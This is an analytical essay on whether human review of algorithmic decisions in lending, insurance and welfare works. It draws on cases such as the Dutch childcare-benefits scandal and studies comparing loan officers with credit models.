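An agency that wants people and software to work together must also test them together, first with ordinary volunteers in a lab and then with the staff who will do the work. After launch, it must keep records that show, for example, whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than for another.

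In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body approves or rejects it. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

Dana's loan fits the first category fairly well, so Green's procedure might leave it to the model. Walter's case needs more discretion, so the physician would decide, and the insurer would have to prove that the one-page summary improves the physician's decisions before using it. That seems to me better than requiring a signature, because it addresses what went wrong.

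But the procedure favors the existing human process, because only the algorithm has to be tested, even though Meehl's successors found that experts rarely beat formulas. A fair version would also test the physicians without the software. The second stage also works poorly for private companies, because no city council votes on a lender's scorecard. A regulator would have to act for the public, so much would depend on how good the regulator is.

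### What is the person there to do?

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) traces much of the trouble to the "MABA-MABA trap". The name is short for "men are better at" and "machines are better at", two lists that engineers have drawn up since 1951 to divide work between people and machines. Machines are better at repetitive tasks, for example, and people at improvising. The trap is that a lawmaker who reads the lists may conclude that adding a person to a machine gives the strengths of both.

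Adding a person to an automated system can combine the weaknesses of both instead of their strengths, leaving slow, inconsistent people working with a rigid machine. Automation also changes the person's job. A physician who used to read charts now checks summaries, which takes a different kind of attention, and may get worse at reading charts. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, found that lawmakers in five areas of law, including railroad safety and automated phone calls, had added or removed a human to protect some value and often made that value less secure.

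*Humans in the Loop* lists nine roles that a person might fill.

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, and adjust for unusual circumstances |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Spare people from being treated as objects |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility |
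| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system |

These roles need different people and working conditions. Walter's physician needs time with all 60 pages to correct errors, while the insurer needs someone to answer the phone and give his wife reasons. Friction might have helped the Australians who received Robodebt notices, but it harms a stroke patient waiting for a bed. If a statute merely requires a physician to review denials, without specifying which of these roles the review should serve, nobody can later establish whether it worked.

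Crootof and colleagues disagree among themselves about how far to trust algorithms, and they don't argue for or against human decisions in general. They want lawmakers to decide what role the human should play, then regulate the whole arrangement of people, software and workload. Michigan's response to the MiDAS lawsuits shows why the whole arrangement matters. The state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud, but many of the earlier findings that involved staff had also been wrong. The promise would achieve little unless the state also changed what those employees had to check.

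### People who only seem to decide

A person can also be present only for show. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes between whether a human influences a decision and whether one appears to. It calls a process that looks human but isn't "skeuomorphic humanity". A skeuomorph is a design feature that has lost its function, like the shutter click on a phone camera. In the paper's everyday example, a clerk at a motor vehicle office refuses a digital insurance card and has no authority to make an exception. The driver thinks a good argument might help because a person is standing there.

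The harm goes beyond the driver's wasted time. People who believe someone has already considered their case may not contest it, and voters can't debate whether to automate a decision if they think humans still make it. If Walter's physician is only allowed to confirm that the boxes on the checklist are empty, the signature on his denial letter misleads him both as a patient who could contest the denial and as a voter. An honest letter would say that software applied the criteria and name someone who can depart from them.

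The opposite mismatch, a process that looks automated but depends on hidden workers, is also common. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe how workers in Colombia steered delivery robots on a Berkeley campus. A rule limited to solely automated decisions would not cover such a process, even if the workers knew little or nothing about the person affected.

The person who signs can also end up taking the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash, except that they protect the system's reputation instead of a driver. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no gauge that directly showed how much water was in the reactor. Other readings misled them into thinking there was too much, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Early press coverage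 blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and designers had built a control room that hid the problem.

When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been watching a phone and deserved some of the blame. But Uber had designed a job that required staring at a road for hours with almost nothing to do, which people are known to be bad at.

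Lawmakers should look at who sets the pace of decisions. If an insurer expects a decision every three minutes, penalties for missed notes should fall on the insurer and the managers who set that quota.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud while its officials were in the loop.

The Dutch tax authority has run the country's childcare benefit since 2005. In 2013 it began scoring applications with a model that estimated how likely each one was to contain errors. The model used a few dozen indicators and kept learning from new cases, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that non-citizens received higher risk scores.

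The model selected cases for investigation, which BTW Media stresses was not the final decision. But the officials who took over knew only that the computer had flagged the family as suspicious, and couldn't see what had produced the score. The authority suspended the family's benefits and asked for more evidence, often refusing to tell parents what was missing.

The officials also worked under bad incentives, because the authority had to recover enough money from supposed fraudsters to cover the cost of finding them. It punished small mistakes severely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mother's childcare cost €12,000 a year, the benefit paid €10,000, and she paid €1,700 of the remaining €2,000. The authority could demand the whole €10,000 back at once over the missing €300. A missing signature could have the same effect. Families lost their homes, and some marriages ended.

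The official findings came slowly:

- In July 2020 the data protection regulator called the authority's use of dual nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The authority should have deleted those records in 2014, but still held them on 1.4 million people in 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).
- In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed the government, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned the next month.
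- In 2021 the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million, as Enforcement Tracker records. It added €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, Dutch News (2022) reported.
- In 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry found that the state had been "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights", according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

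A sign-off rule would have changed little, because officials already made the decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR also fits the case badly, because it focuses on solely automated decisions. The case is strong evidence for Green's view that having a human involved can hide a bad system.

The scandal is weaker evidence that testing the model would have been enough. The model was used to find errors in applications. A more accurate one would have found more parents with a missing signature, and the authority would have ruined more families. Amnesty International itself describes the model as a small part of the scandal. The repayment rule caused much of the harm, and anyone who audited only the software would have missed it.

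The second inquiry recommended that the state bring back the human touch in its dealings with the public, a lesson Green might not draw. The recommendation is compatible with Green's argument, because parents needed much more than an official's signature at the end of an investigation. They needed an official who would tell them which document was missing and could forgive a late one.

### Proof that the system works

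Proof of performance before use is the substitute for case-by-case review that is closest to Green's proposal. Walter's insurer could plant a decisive note in 300 test files and count how many the software misses. If it misses none, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 3/300, or 1%, by a rule of thumb called the rule of three. Across a million requests, that could still mean nearly 10,000 missed notes. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, the insurer would need 3,000 test files without a miss.

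Such a test makes wrongful denials less likely but does not help a patient who has already been wrongly denied. It also finds only the faults that someone thought to test for. A lender that checks its model against old credit files normally assumes those files are correct, so its test would not reveal that one of Dana's balances belongs to a stranger.

### Outcome testing

Regulators can also examine results after launch. In insurance, Colorado has done the most work on this, under a 2021 law against unfair discrimination through algorithms and outside consumer data. The state already requires life insurers to have governance programs, and in 2025 it extended that requirement to car and health insurers. Testing would be the next step. Under a September 2023 draft, life insurers would estimate applicants' race from names and addresses, since they don't usually ask about it, and compare approval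 rates by race. An insurer that found a statistically significant gap of five percentage points or more would have to find out which data caused it.

If an insurer approved 80% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants, the seven-point gap would trigger that investigation. Another common measure divides the lower rate by the higher, which gives 0.91 here, above the 0.8 threshold that American employment regulators use as a rule of thumb. So the same insurer could pass or fail depending on which measure the regulator picked.

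Outcome testing can find a pattern that no single reviewer would notice, and it would have been useful in the Netherlands. But it measures fairness between groups, so a lender that refused one applicant in five at random would pass. The testing also wouldn't help Dana, because a mix-up over names can happen in any group.

### Supervising the models

American bank regulators have long expected banks to check their own models, but they have just relaxed that expectation. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other agencies on 17 April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011.

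Much of the new text is sensible. It recommends that banks test models before use, monitor them afterwards, compare their predictions with real outcomes and check vendor products. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough independence and standing to force a change. Dana would benefit from a lender that did all this.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that ignores it will not face "supervisory criticism" for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor practices break a law or make a bank unsafe. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover a bank's use of a language model to summarize loan files. Regulators planned to ask for public comment on those systems, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR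 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

A more basic mismatch is that the agencies define model risk by the financial harm that can follow from relying on a model's output, and their examples are losses and bad decisions at the bank. A default shows up in the bank's accounts, but rejecting Dana doesn't, because the bank never learns that she would have repaid.

State insurance regulators are building a tool that comes closer to what Walter needs. The NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool is a set of questionnaires that examiners can send to an insurer. They cover how much AI the company uses, how it governs that AI, the details of its high-risk systems and the data behind them. Twelve states began a pilot in 2026. An examiner could learn from the answers that software writes the summaries physicians rely on. That might lead to better summaries next year, but examiners don't reopen individual denials,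 and their findings depend on how accurately and fully the insurer answers.

### Specific reasons

Unlike an audit, a statement of reasons goes to the person the institution refused. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must usually send Dana a notice within 30 days, and the reasons must be specific, so the lender can't just tell her that her score was too low.

With a formula like her lender's, finding the reasons is simple. For each fact, analysts take the difference between Dana's value and a reference value, such as the average for approved borrowers, and multiply it by the weight:

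contribution of a fact = *b* × (*x* − reference value)

They then rank the results. The gap between Dana's 14% risk and the 9% she should have had is about 0.5 on the scale the formula uses to add up the factors before converting the total to a probability. If her recent applications contributed 0.3 and her short time in her job 0.2, her card balances, at 0.5, would rank first.

The notice would therefore be accurate, but Dana still wouldn't know that one of the cards isn't hers. She needs her credit report to find that out. The lender must name the bureau it used and tell her she can get a free copy. If she disputes the balance, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and then she can apply again.

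This route can work without any underwriter reconsidering Dana's case. In a Federal Trade Commission study of 1,001 consumers, published in 2013, about one in five had an error that a credit bureau corrected after a dispute, and about one in 20 moved into a better risk category as a result. But the study's staff helped participants review their reports. Dana would have to review hers alone, and if she needed the $8,000 this month, the correction would come too late.

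Being given reasons also helps Walter's wife, as long as page 41 is enough to answer them. But if the criteria don't fit Walter, she needs to reach someone with the authority to set them aside.

### Making the firm pay

Unlike the other substitutes, liability spares lawmakers from having to decide whether human review works. A company that pays for its mistakes has a reason to hire reviewers wherever they prevent more harm than they cost. Where they don't, it can spend the money on better software.

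Actual liability rules have many more gaps. Julie Miller of Oregon had the same problem as Dana, and spent about two years trying to get the credit bureau Equifax to remove a stranger's debts from her file. In 2013 a jury awarded her $18.6 million, which a judge later cut to about $1.8 million. A verdict like that gives bureaus a reason to match names more carefully. But few people will sue over an $8,000 loan, and a lender that relied on the bureau's report in good faith may have broken no law.

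If Walter were in a workplace health plan governed by ERISA, he could generally recover the benefit the plan wrongly denied and perhaps his legal fees, but no damages for never walking again. Suppose a plan wrongly denies ten stays costing $20,000 each, and one patient sues and wins. The plan pays $20,000 and keeps the other $180,000. Under that rule, liability does little to discourage careless denials, so lawmakers who want to rely on liability would first have to change what patients can recover.

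Europe has a similar gap. Its revised product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover software only when it causes harm such as injury, property damage or lost data, which excludes being refused a loan.

### New York's audit law

New York City has tried one of these substitutes long enough to produce evidence. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated hiring tools must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no passing score.

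For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify. An employer can therefore avoid a rule meant to replace human oversight by deciding that its recruiters weigh other things too, and publish nothing.

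Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer agency had received only two complaints in about two years. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

Rejecting all audits because of this one would be unfair. The city wrote a narrow definition, relied on complaints from applicants who rarely know what software an employer uses, and set small fines. A bank examiner who can demand records has far more power. Still, supporters of human backstops can fairly say that institutional oversight can also become a formality, just as a physician can sign without reading.

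### Who helps the person already refused?

Critics of this approach can also point to the Netherlands. After the cabinet's resignation and two fines, the data protection regulator still found that "very little has changed" in how agencies use algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission was still urging a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination. Amnesty International had blamed fragmented supervision with too few binding powers. If neither institutions nor their regulators oversee well, shifting the duty from individual decisions to the institution may only mean that oversight fails at a higher level.

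Even a competent regulator judges a system by its error rates. If it approves one that wrongly denies 2% of patients, Walter may be among them, and the audit gives him no one to call. Green rejects simply removing human oversight, but objects that review on request puts the burden of seeking it on people the system has already harmed. That is true, but it is a reason to make review easier to get rather than to drop it, because none of the institutional substitutes reopens a file unless somebody asks.

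Regulators also need those requests, because the lender's own tests will keep missing mix-ups like Dana's. Suppose 200 refused applicants a year show that a balance isn't theirs. If the lender has to report that number, an examiner can see that the bureau is matching names badly and order a fix that also helps people who never complained.

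## Whether people or models make better lending decisions

A lender can count the refused applicants who prove that a balance on their credit report isn't theirs, but not those who would have repaid, because it never lent them the money. Many comparisons of underwriters and models ignore this missing information. In the best experiment so far, which covered ordinary car loans, the model did better than the underwriters. Studies of lending to small firms and of lending during the pandemic have found that human judgment helped, but those studies are weaker.

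### The loans nobody made

Researchers learn how a case turns out (its "label") only if somebody selected it, and people don't select cases at random. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

Suppose a model gives each of 200 applicants a 20% risk of default. Underwriters phone the employers, lend to the 50 applicants with the steadiest jobs, and refuse the other 150. Four of the 50 default, or 8%. Another 36 would have defaulted among the 150 who were refused, so the model was right about the group as a whole. But an analyst who checks it against only the 50 loans will conclude that it exaggerates the risk, and that the lender could approve everyone with this score. Dana's lender gains $900 on a good loan and loses $6,000 on a bad one, so the 50 loans would earn it $17,400, while lending to all 200 applicants would lose it $96,000.

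Random assignment solves part of the problem. Suppose a lender sends 1,000 random applications to a lenient underwriter, who approves 800, of which 64 default. It sends another 1,000 to a strict underwriter, who approves 600, of which 30 default. Because the two groups of applications are alike, the lenient underwriter's extra 200 loans account for about 34 defaults. Their default rate is therefore about 17%, well above the 13% at which the lender breaks even.

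The analyst can then have a model discard the riskiest 200 of the lenient underwriter's 800 loans. If the remaining 600 include fewer than 30 defaults, the model has outperformed the strict underwriter at the same approval rate. This method gives no information about the 200 people whom even the lenient underwriter refused.

In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021), Dobbie and colleagues used differences between examiners in this way at a British high-cost lender. The examiners were turning away more immigrants and older applicants than was best for long-run profit. This happened because the firm assessed examiners on a short-run measure, by which they showed no bias.

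The choice of measure matters just as much when comparing people with models. A lender can cut its default rate to zero by lending to nobody, and it can raise its profit by charging everyone more, but neither would help Dana. Default rate, profit, access to credit and equal treatment are separate measures, and a process can do well on one and badly on another.

### A randomized test on car loans

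Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009) found in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* that automated credit scoring raised one large car lender's profit by about $1,000 a loan. About half of the gain came from screening out risky borrowers and half from offering safer ones larger loans. Some economists still thought loan officers had an edge over models. An article that the World Economic Forum (2014) republished called lending "one area where man can still beat the machines", even though the model it compared with loan officers used more than 700 facts about each borrower.

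The strongest evidence against that view comes from a large American car lender that introduced automated underwriting in 2013. The lender randomly assigned each application to the new system or to a human underwriter. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied about 2 million of these applications, from 4,000 dealerships, and the 140,000 resulting loans. The machine's loans were 10.2% more profitable, and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points (6.8%) lower. The default figures imply that nearly a quarter of the human-underwritten loans defaulted, so these borrowers were much riskier than a typical bank's.

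The machine's interest rates were also 0.44 percentage points higher, so some of its advantage came at borrowers' expense. A borrower who was going to repay anyway would have been better off with a human.

Jansen and colleagues found two reasons for the machine's advantage. One was the underwriters' incentives. Car dealers collect offers from several lenders, so an underwriter who wants to win the deal has a reason to quote a low rate. The lender in the study required an exception and a higher rate for risky borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters made many loans to risky borrowers just below that limit, at low rates. Three years later, the machine's loans in the same range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower. The lender might have achieved some of this improvement by paying its underwriters differently.

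The other reason was the complexity of the loans. In the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and the machine performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse than the machine on risky and complicated ones. Lenders commonly let software decide the easy cases and send the hard ones to staff, which at this company would have given people the loans they were worst at.

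Because the lender assigned applications at random, this is a fair comparison of two complete processes. It doesn't measure how many good borrowers either process refused. Like most of the critics' evidence, it also compares a person alone with a machine alone.

### When the pandemic made old data unreliable

A model learns from past loans, so it may fail when the economy suddenly changes. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) tested this on American car loans made before and after COVID-19 arrived. At Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies, the share of loans approved by software jumped at certain credit scores, such as 720 at Nissan. Borrowers just above and just below a cutoff are very similar, so the jump works a little like random assignment.

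Before the pandemic, automated and human-approved loans near the cutoffs performed about equally. Afterwards, the automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely to do so within three years.

The second number, 14.3 points, is hard to take literally, because only 2.7% of all the loans in the sample defaulted within three years. It is this large because of the method. Crossing a cutoff moved only about 6% to 8% of loans from a person to software, and the method in effect divides the difference in defaults by that share. A rise in defaults of roughly 0.8 points at the cutoff would therefore be enough to produce the 14.3. If anything else changed at the same scores during the pandemic, such as the interest rates that lenders tie to them, the division would magnify its effect on defaults too.

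The direction of the result is more believable than its size. Khoei found that once the pandemic began, human underwriters made shorter loans and lent less relative to the car's value. Lenders that had fully automated their decisions also did worse than those that used both people and models, mainly on loans to borrowers with low incomes or low credit scores. That comparison doesn't depend on the cutoffs, though the two kinds of lender may differ in other ways.

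Mixed lenders sent only slightly more applications to their staff, apparently because they had too few trained underwriters and couldn't hire more in time. A lender that wants people available in a crisis has to keep employing them in ordinary years, and a bank supervisor might reasonably insist on that. But the need for staff in a crisis is a weak reason to give Dana a right to review, since her lender's model failed because of a stranger's debt, not a recession.

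### People who can adjust the model

Most of these laws add a person to a model, and a few experiments have tested that arrangement. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with 428 companies that sold goods to other businesses on credit. All of them used a platform whose neural network recommended a credit limit for each customer. The researchers gave a random half of the companies a slider for raising or lowering the limit. Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more in those companies' portfolios than in the others.

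All of the improvement came from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably knew little. The slider made no difference for customers with more public information. For customers that several suppliers were competing for, it made payment worse, while sales orders grew. Staff seem to have accepted more risk to win business, which might be good for the company but isn't the same as predicting payment better.

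The 13% figure warrants caution for several reasons. Companies in the sample already departed from the recommended limits by 62% on average, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Costello and colleagues didn't register their subgroups in advance, and one of the researchers advises the platform's owner. Two months is also too short to learn much about defaults.

Tian Lu and Yingjie Zhang ran a similar test on consumers, at a Chinese company that makes very small loans. The evaluators saw 12 standard facts about each applicant and 60 unusual ones, including alcohol purchases and how often the person visited cinemas or hospitals. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), the default rates were:

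| Who decided, with all the data | Default rate |
|---|---|
| People alone | 10.6% |
| Model alone | 5.2% |
| People who saw the model's recommendation and its reasons | 3.1% |

People who saw the model's reasons did better than people or the model alone, as supporters of human sign-off would hope. They also partly corrected the model's bias toward men, which arose because it treated spending on online games as a sign of creditworthiness. But the combination helped only when evaluators had both the reasons and the larger set of data. That data included where borrowers had been, which many would object to a stranger reading. The school doesn't give approval rates, so defaults could have fallen partly because evaluators refused more people.

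In an interview about a later field experiment (Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026), Lu says the model was usually right, and evaluators improved on it by overruling a small number of recommendations whose stated reasons contradicted each other. This reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. Evaluators who frequently disagreed with the model made decisions worse. Showing evaluators the model's reasons hardly changed how often they disagreed with it, but made them better at choosing when to disagree.

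Reviewers don't always get those reasons. Khoei writes that when an American car lender's software refers an application to an analyst, the analyst can't fully see which factors led to the recommendation. That keeps the analyst's judgment independent, but it also hides the contradictions that Lu's evaluators used.

Human review can also leave a borrower who asks for it worse off, even when it helps the lender. LendingClub, an American online lender, randomly selected some borrowers for checks in which staff could review the algorithm's decision. *Second Opinions* finds that borrowers reviewed by people paid significantly higher interest rates than unreviewed borrowers with identical credit profiles. The increases helped predict default even after accounting for the AI's prediction, so the reviewers had apparently noticed real risk that the AI had missed.

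### A lender that brought its officers back

Loan officers at a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, made its lending decisions until 2020, when an AI system took over all of them. In mid-2023 the company hired officers again, after regulators capped its interest rate at 24% and competition pushed it toward less familiar customers. Now the AI recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A randomly assigned officer then interviews the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the decision.

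*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI's recommendations with the officers' terms on 18,490 loans from 2024. The last row of the table uses the researchers' estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned.

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | CNY 126,947 | CNY 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
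| Length of credit line | 17 months | 25 months |
| Profit | CNY 12,109 | CNY 13,153 |

The officers lent more and charged less, yet still earned the company more, by an average of about 0.2% of the amount lent. But their changes reduced the profit on 43% of the loans.

The estimated gain of 0.2% depends heavily on assumptions about loans that nobody made, and it is small enough that a modest error in those assumptions could erase it. The officers had overruled a recommended refusal in 61% of the sample. The researchers assume that if the refusal had stood, the company would have lent the money to someone else at its average rate and with the same likelihood of default. This assumption gives the AI little credit for defaults that its refusals would have prevented. Chinese privacy law also stops the company from keeping files on rejected applicants, so no one can check how many would have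 repaid.

The comparisons between officers' decisions are more useful, because most errors in the estimate should affect all the decisions alike. Officers added more value when their notes recorded something the AI lacked, such as a son willing to support the family business. They added less when the borrower came from their hometown, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and during the busiest hours. The hometown effect was about 1% of the amount lent, five times the average gain from having an officer.

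In July 2024 the company began counting defaults in its officers' evaluations. After that, hometown ties and pressure to approve more loans did less damage, and the extra information helped more, but tiredness and distrust of the AI did more harm. Any lender that adds reviewers to comply with a law will also have to decide what to reward them for.

In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, Liu (2022) studied another Chinese small-business lender and found a similar division of abilities. A model was much better than the loan officers at using data already in the file, but the officers were better at getting new facts. They focused on a few striking items, such as a sudden jump in cash flow, and treated them as warnings to ask more questions.

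### Who pays more, and who gets refused

Average profits and defaults don't show whether similar borrowers get similar treatment. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett et al., 2022) checks this using mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These two government-backed companies take over the default risk on many American home loans for a fee based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. When two borrowers fall in the same bands for both measures, default risk can't justify the lender charging them different interest rates. Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher rates, which cost them about $450 million a year in total across the types of mortgage studied.

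An early version of the paper became well known for finding that online lenders discriminated about 40% less than lenders that met customers face to face. But in the published version, the gaps on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were similar at both kinds of lender, and online lenders did better only on some government-insured mortgages. An algorithm that sets prices by predicting which customers won't shop around can overcharge the same people a loan officer would.

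Automation helped Black business owners get loans during the pandemic. Under the US Paycheck Protection Program, lenders chose whom to serve but bore almost no credit risk, because the government guaranteed the loans. Howell and colleagues, in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024), found that automated online lenders made more than half of the loans to Black-owned firms in their sample, but fewer than a fifth of all loans. The pattern was stronger in areas with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, their lending to Black-owned firms rose. Bias among staff isn't the only explanation, since automation also made small loans worth a bank's time and let it serve distant customers. Because defaults hardly mattered to the lenders, these findings are evidence about access to credit, not about how well people or models judge risk.

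A more accurate model can widen racial and ethnic gaps in lending. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster et al., 2022) compared a traditional formula with a machine-learning model on millions of US mortgages. The machine-learning model predicted default more accurately and would have approved slightly more people, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit, and differences in interest rates grew. A human underwriter wouldn't necessarily narrow these gaps.

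Underwriters can also ask a language model for a recommendation, which adds a risk of racial bias. Bowen and colleagues tested several models in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), using real applications and varying only the stated race and credit score. Black applicants needed scores about 120 points higher to be approved as often as white applicants. Telling the models to avoid bias almost eliminated the gap in approvals. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so the 120-point gap is weak evidence about current ones, but a lender can run the same test on a new model before relying on it.

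Reviewers may correct such a bias if they see it, but a lender that pays them by loan performance may discourage them from looking. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants played loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans. They were more likely to overrule the AI if an explanation showed that it had penalized women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they looked at the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations.

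### Discretion as a legal risk

American fair-lending law has long treated a loan officer's judgment as a discrimination risk. The manual that federal bank examiners have used since 2009 tells them to look for subjective criteria, unclear rules on exceptions and a high rate of credit-score overrides. Examiners worry when a bank waives its credit-score cutoff for applicants its staff find sympathetic and most of those applicants are white.

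In 2013 Ally Financial agreed to pay $98 million after regulators alleged that it had let car dealers mark up interest rates as they chose, and that Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers had paid more as a result. Lenders responded by giving their staff and dealers less discretion. Colorado now requires a reviewer with authority to depart from the system's output, which restores some of that discretion.

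A lender can obey both sets of rules. The examiners' manual doesn't forbid exceptions, and a lender that records the reason for each one can check whether similar applicants got the same answer. But even a consistent reviewer can widen a gap between groups if one group asks for review more often. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 100 people in the first group and 50 in the second ask for review. If the reviewer approves 20% of the requests from each group, the first group gets 20 additional loans and the second gets 10. A lender could reduce the difference by offering review to everyone just above its risk cutoff, without waiting for them to ask.

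Federal agencies have recently begun checking less for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral policy harms a protected group more than others. Such a policy can be illegal without a good enough business reason. Disparate treatment, by contrast, means treating similar applicants differently because of race. An April 2025 executive order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In July the regulator of national banks told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

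These changes give a lender thinking only of federal enforcement more reason to automate and less reason to let anyone override the model. If a model uses a variable that happens to disadvantage Black applicants, the usual complaint is disparate impact, but an officer's making exceptions for white applicants and not for similar Black ones is evidence of disparate treatment, which is still illegal. Private plaintiffs and states can still bring some disparate-impact cases, especially over mortgages.

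Colorado has moved in a similar direction. Its 2026 Act dropped mandatory impact assessments and the old duty to prevent disparities between groups, according to the law firm Cooley. The Act kept review on request, but this is a poor replacement for either, because a refused borrower sees only the decision on their own loan.

### What lenders object to

The American Fintech Council (2026), a trade association for online lenders and their partner banks, supported the aims of Colorado's bill but objected that "commercially reasonable" review was too vague. It asked the state to consider lenders' business interests and the cost of human review "at scale". Its members would pay for that review, and the letter gives no estimate of the cost.

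The cost of human review depends mostly on how many refused applicants ask for it. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications and refuses 60,000, and each review costs $60. If 2% of the refused applicants ask, the lender spends $72,000, or $1.80 for each of the 40,000 loans it makes, which is trivial compared with a $900 profit per loan. If half of them ask, it spends $1.8 million, or $45 per loan.

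The share of refused borrowers who request a review could rise to half, though most don't bother today. Fintech Takes expects borrowers to have AI agents that watch their credit files and contest errors for them, and an agent could request a review after every refusal with almost no effort from the borrower. That would make the lenders' objection much stronger. Colorado could respond by letting software correct plain factual errors and keeping the human reviewer for requests that need judgment.

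Cooley notes that the new Act also removes an exemption in the 2024 law, which treated banks and credit unions as compliant if their regulators already held them to equivalent standards. But lenders can use the refusal notices they already send under federal law, and they no longer need a formal risk-management policy for each system. Cooley expects their overall burden to be lighter than before.

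Consumer advocates, including EPIC, worry more that companies will evade responsibility. An exception based on cost would encourage this, because only the lender knows what its reviews cost and how often they change the result. If lenders want the state to take the expense seriously, they should publish both numbers.

### Borrowers the studies leave out

The evidence for models is good where a lender makes many similar loans to people with long credit records. Dana's $8,000 personal loan is of this kind, apart from the wrong balance. The car-loan experiment suggests that requiring underwriters to decide such applications by themselves would raise defaults and lower interest rates a little. It gives no reason to expect them to choose better borrowers.

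People with short or patchy credit records, which lenders call thin files, are a harder case. *How Costly Is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that credit scores predict default less precisely for groups historically underserved by lenders, mainly because their credit reports contain less information. A better algorithm can do little about this without more data. The study estimates that making scores equally precise for everyone would roughly halve the gap in mortgage approvals. An employee might collect the missing information, as the Chinese officers did, but so might software that reads rent payments or bank transactions. Human discretion without new information is unlikely to help, since car-loan underwriters did worse than the machine on complicated applications.

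The evidence is thinnest for cases of hardship or sudden change. For *Crediting Humans* (2025), Züger, Mahlow and colleagues interviewed 19 experts about consumer lending in Germany. The banks' systems show a green, yellow or red light, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst who can decide largely independently. Staff can also bypass the system. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment easily covered the gap, but the system recorded him as having no income.

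A model could handle that man's case if someone added a field for severance pay. But the bank first has to learn that such people exist, and its staff are well placed to notice them. Staff also bring in a different kind of prejudice. In the same study, an adviser complains that colleagues in the credit department refuse customers from a whole industry because one borrower in it once defaulted. Züger and colleagues didn't test whether the exceptions staff made turned out well, so the severance case is only an example of what a person can do and doesn't show how often it happens.

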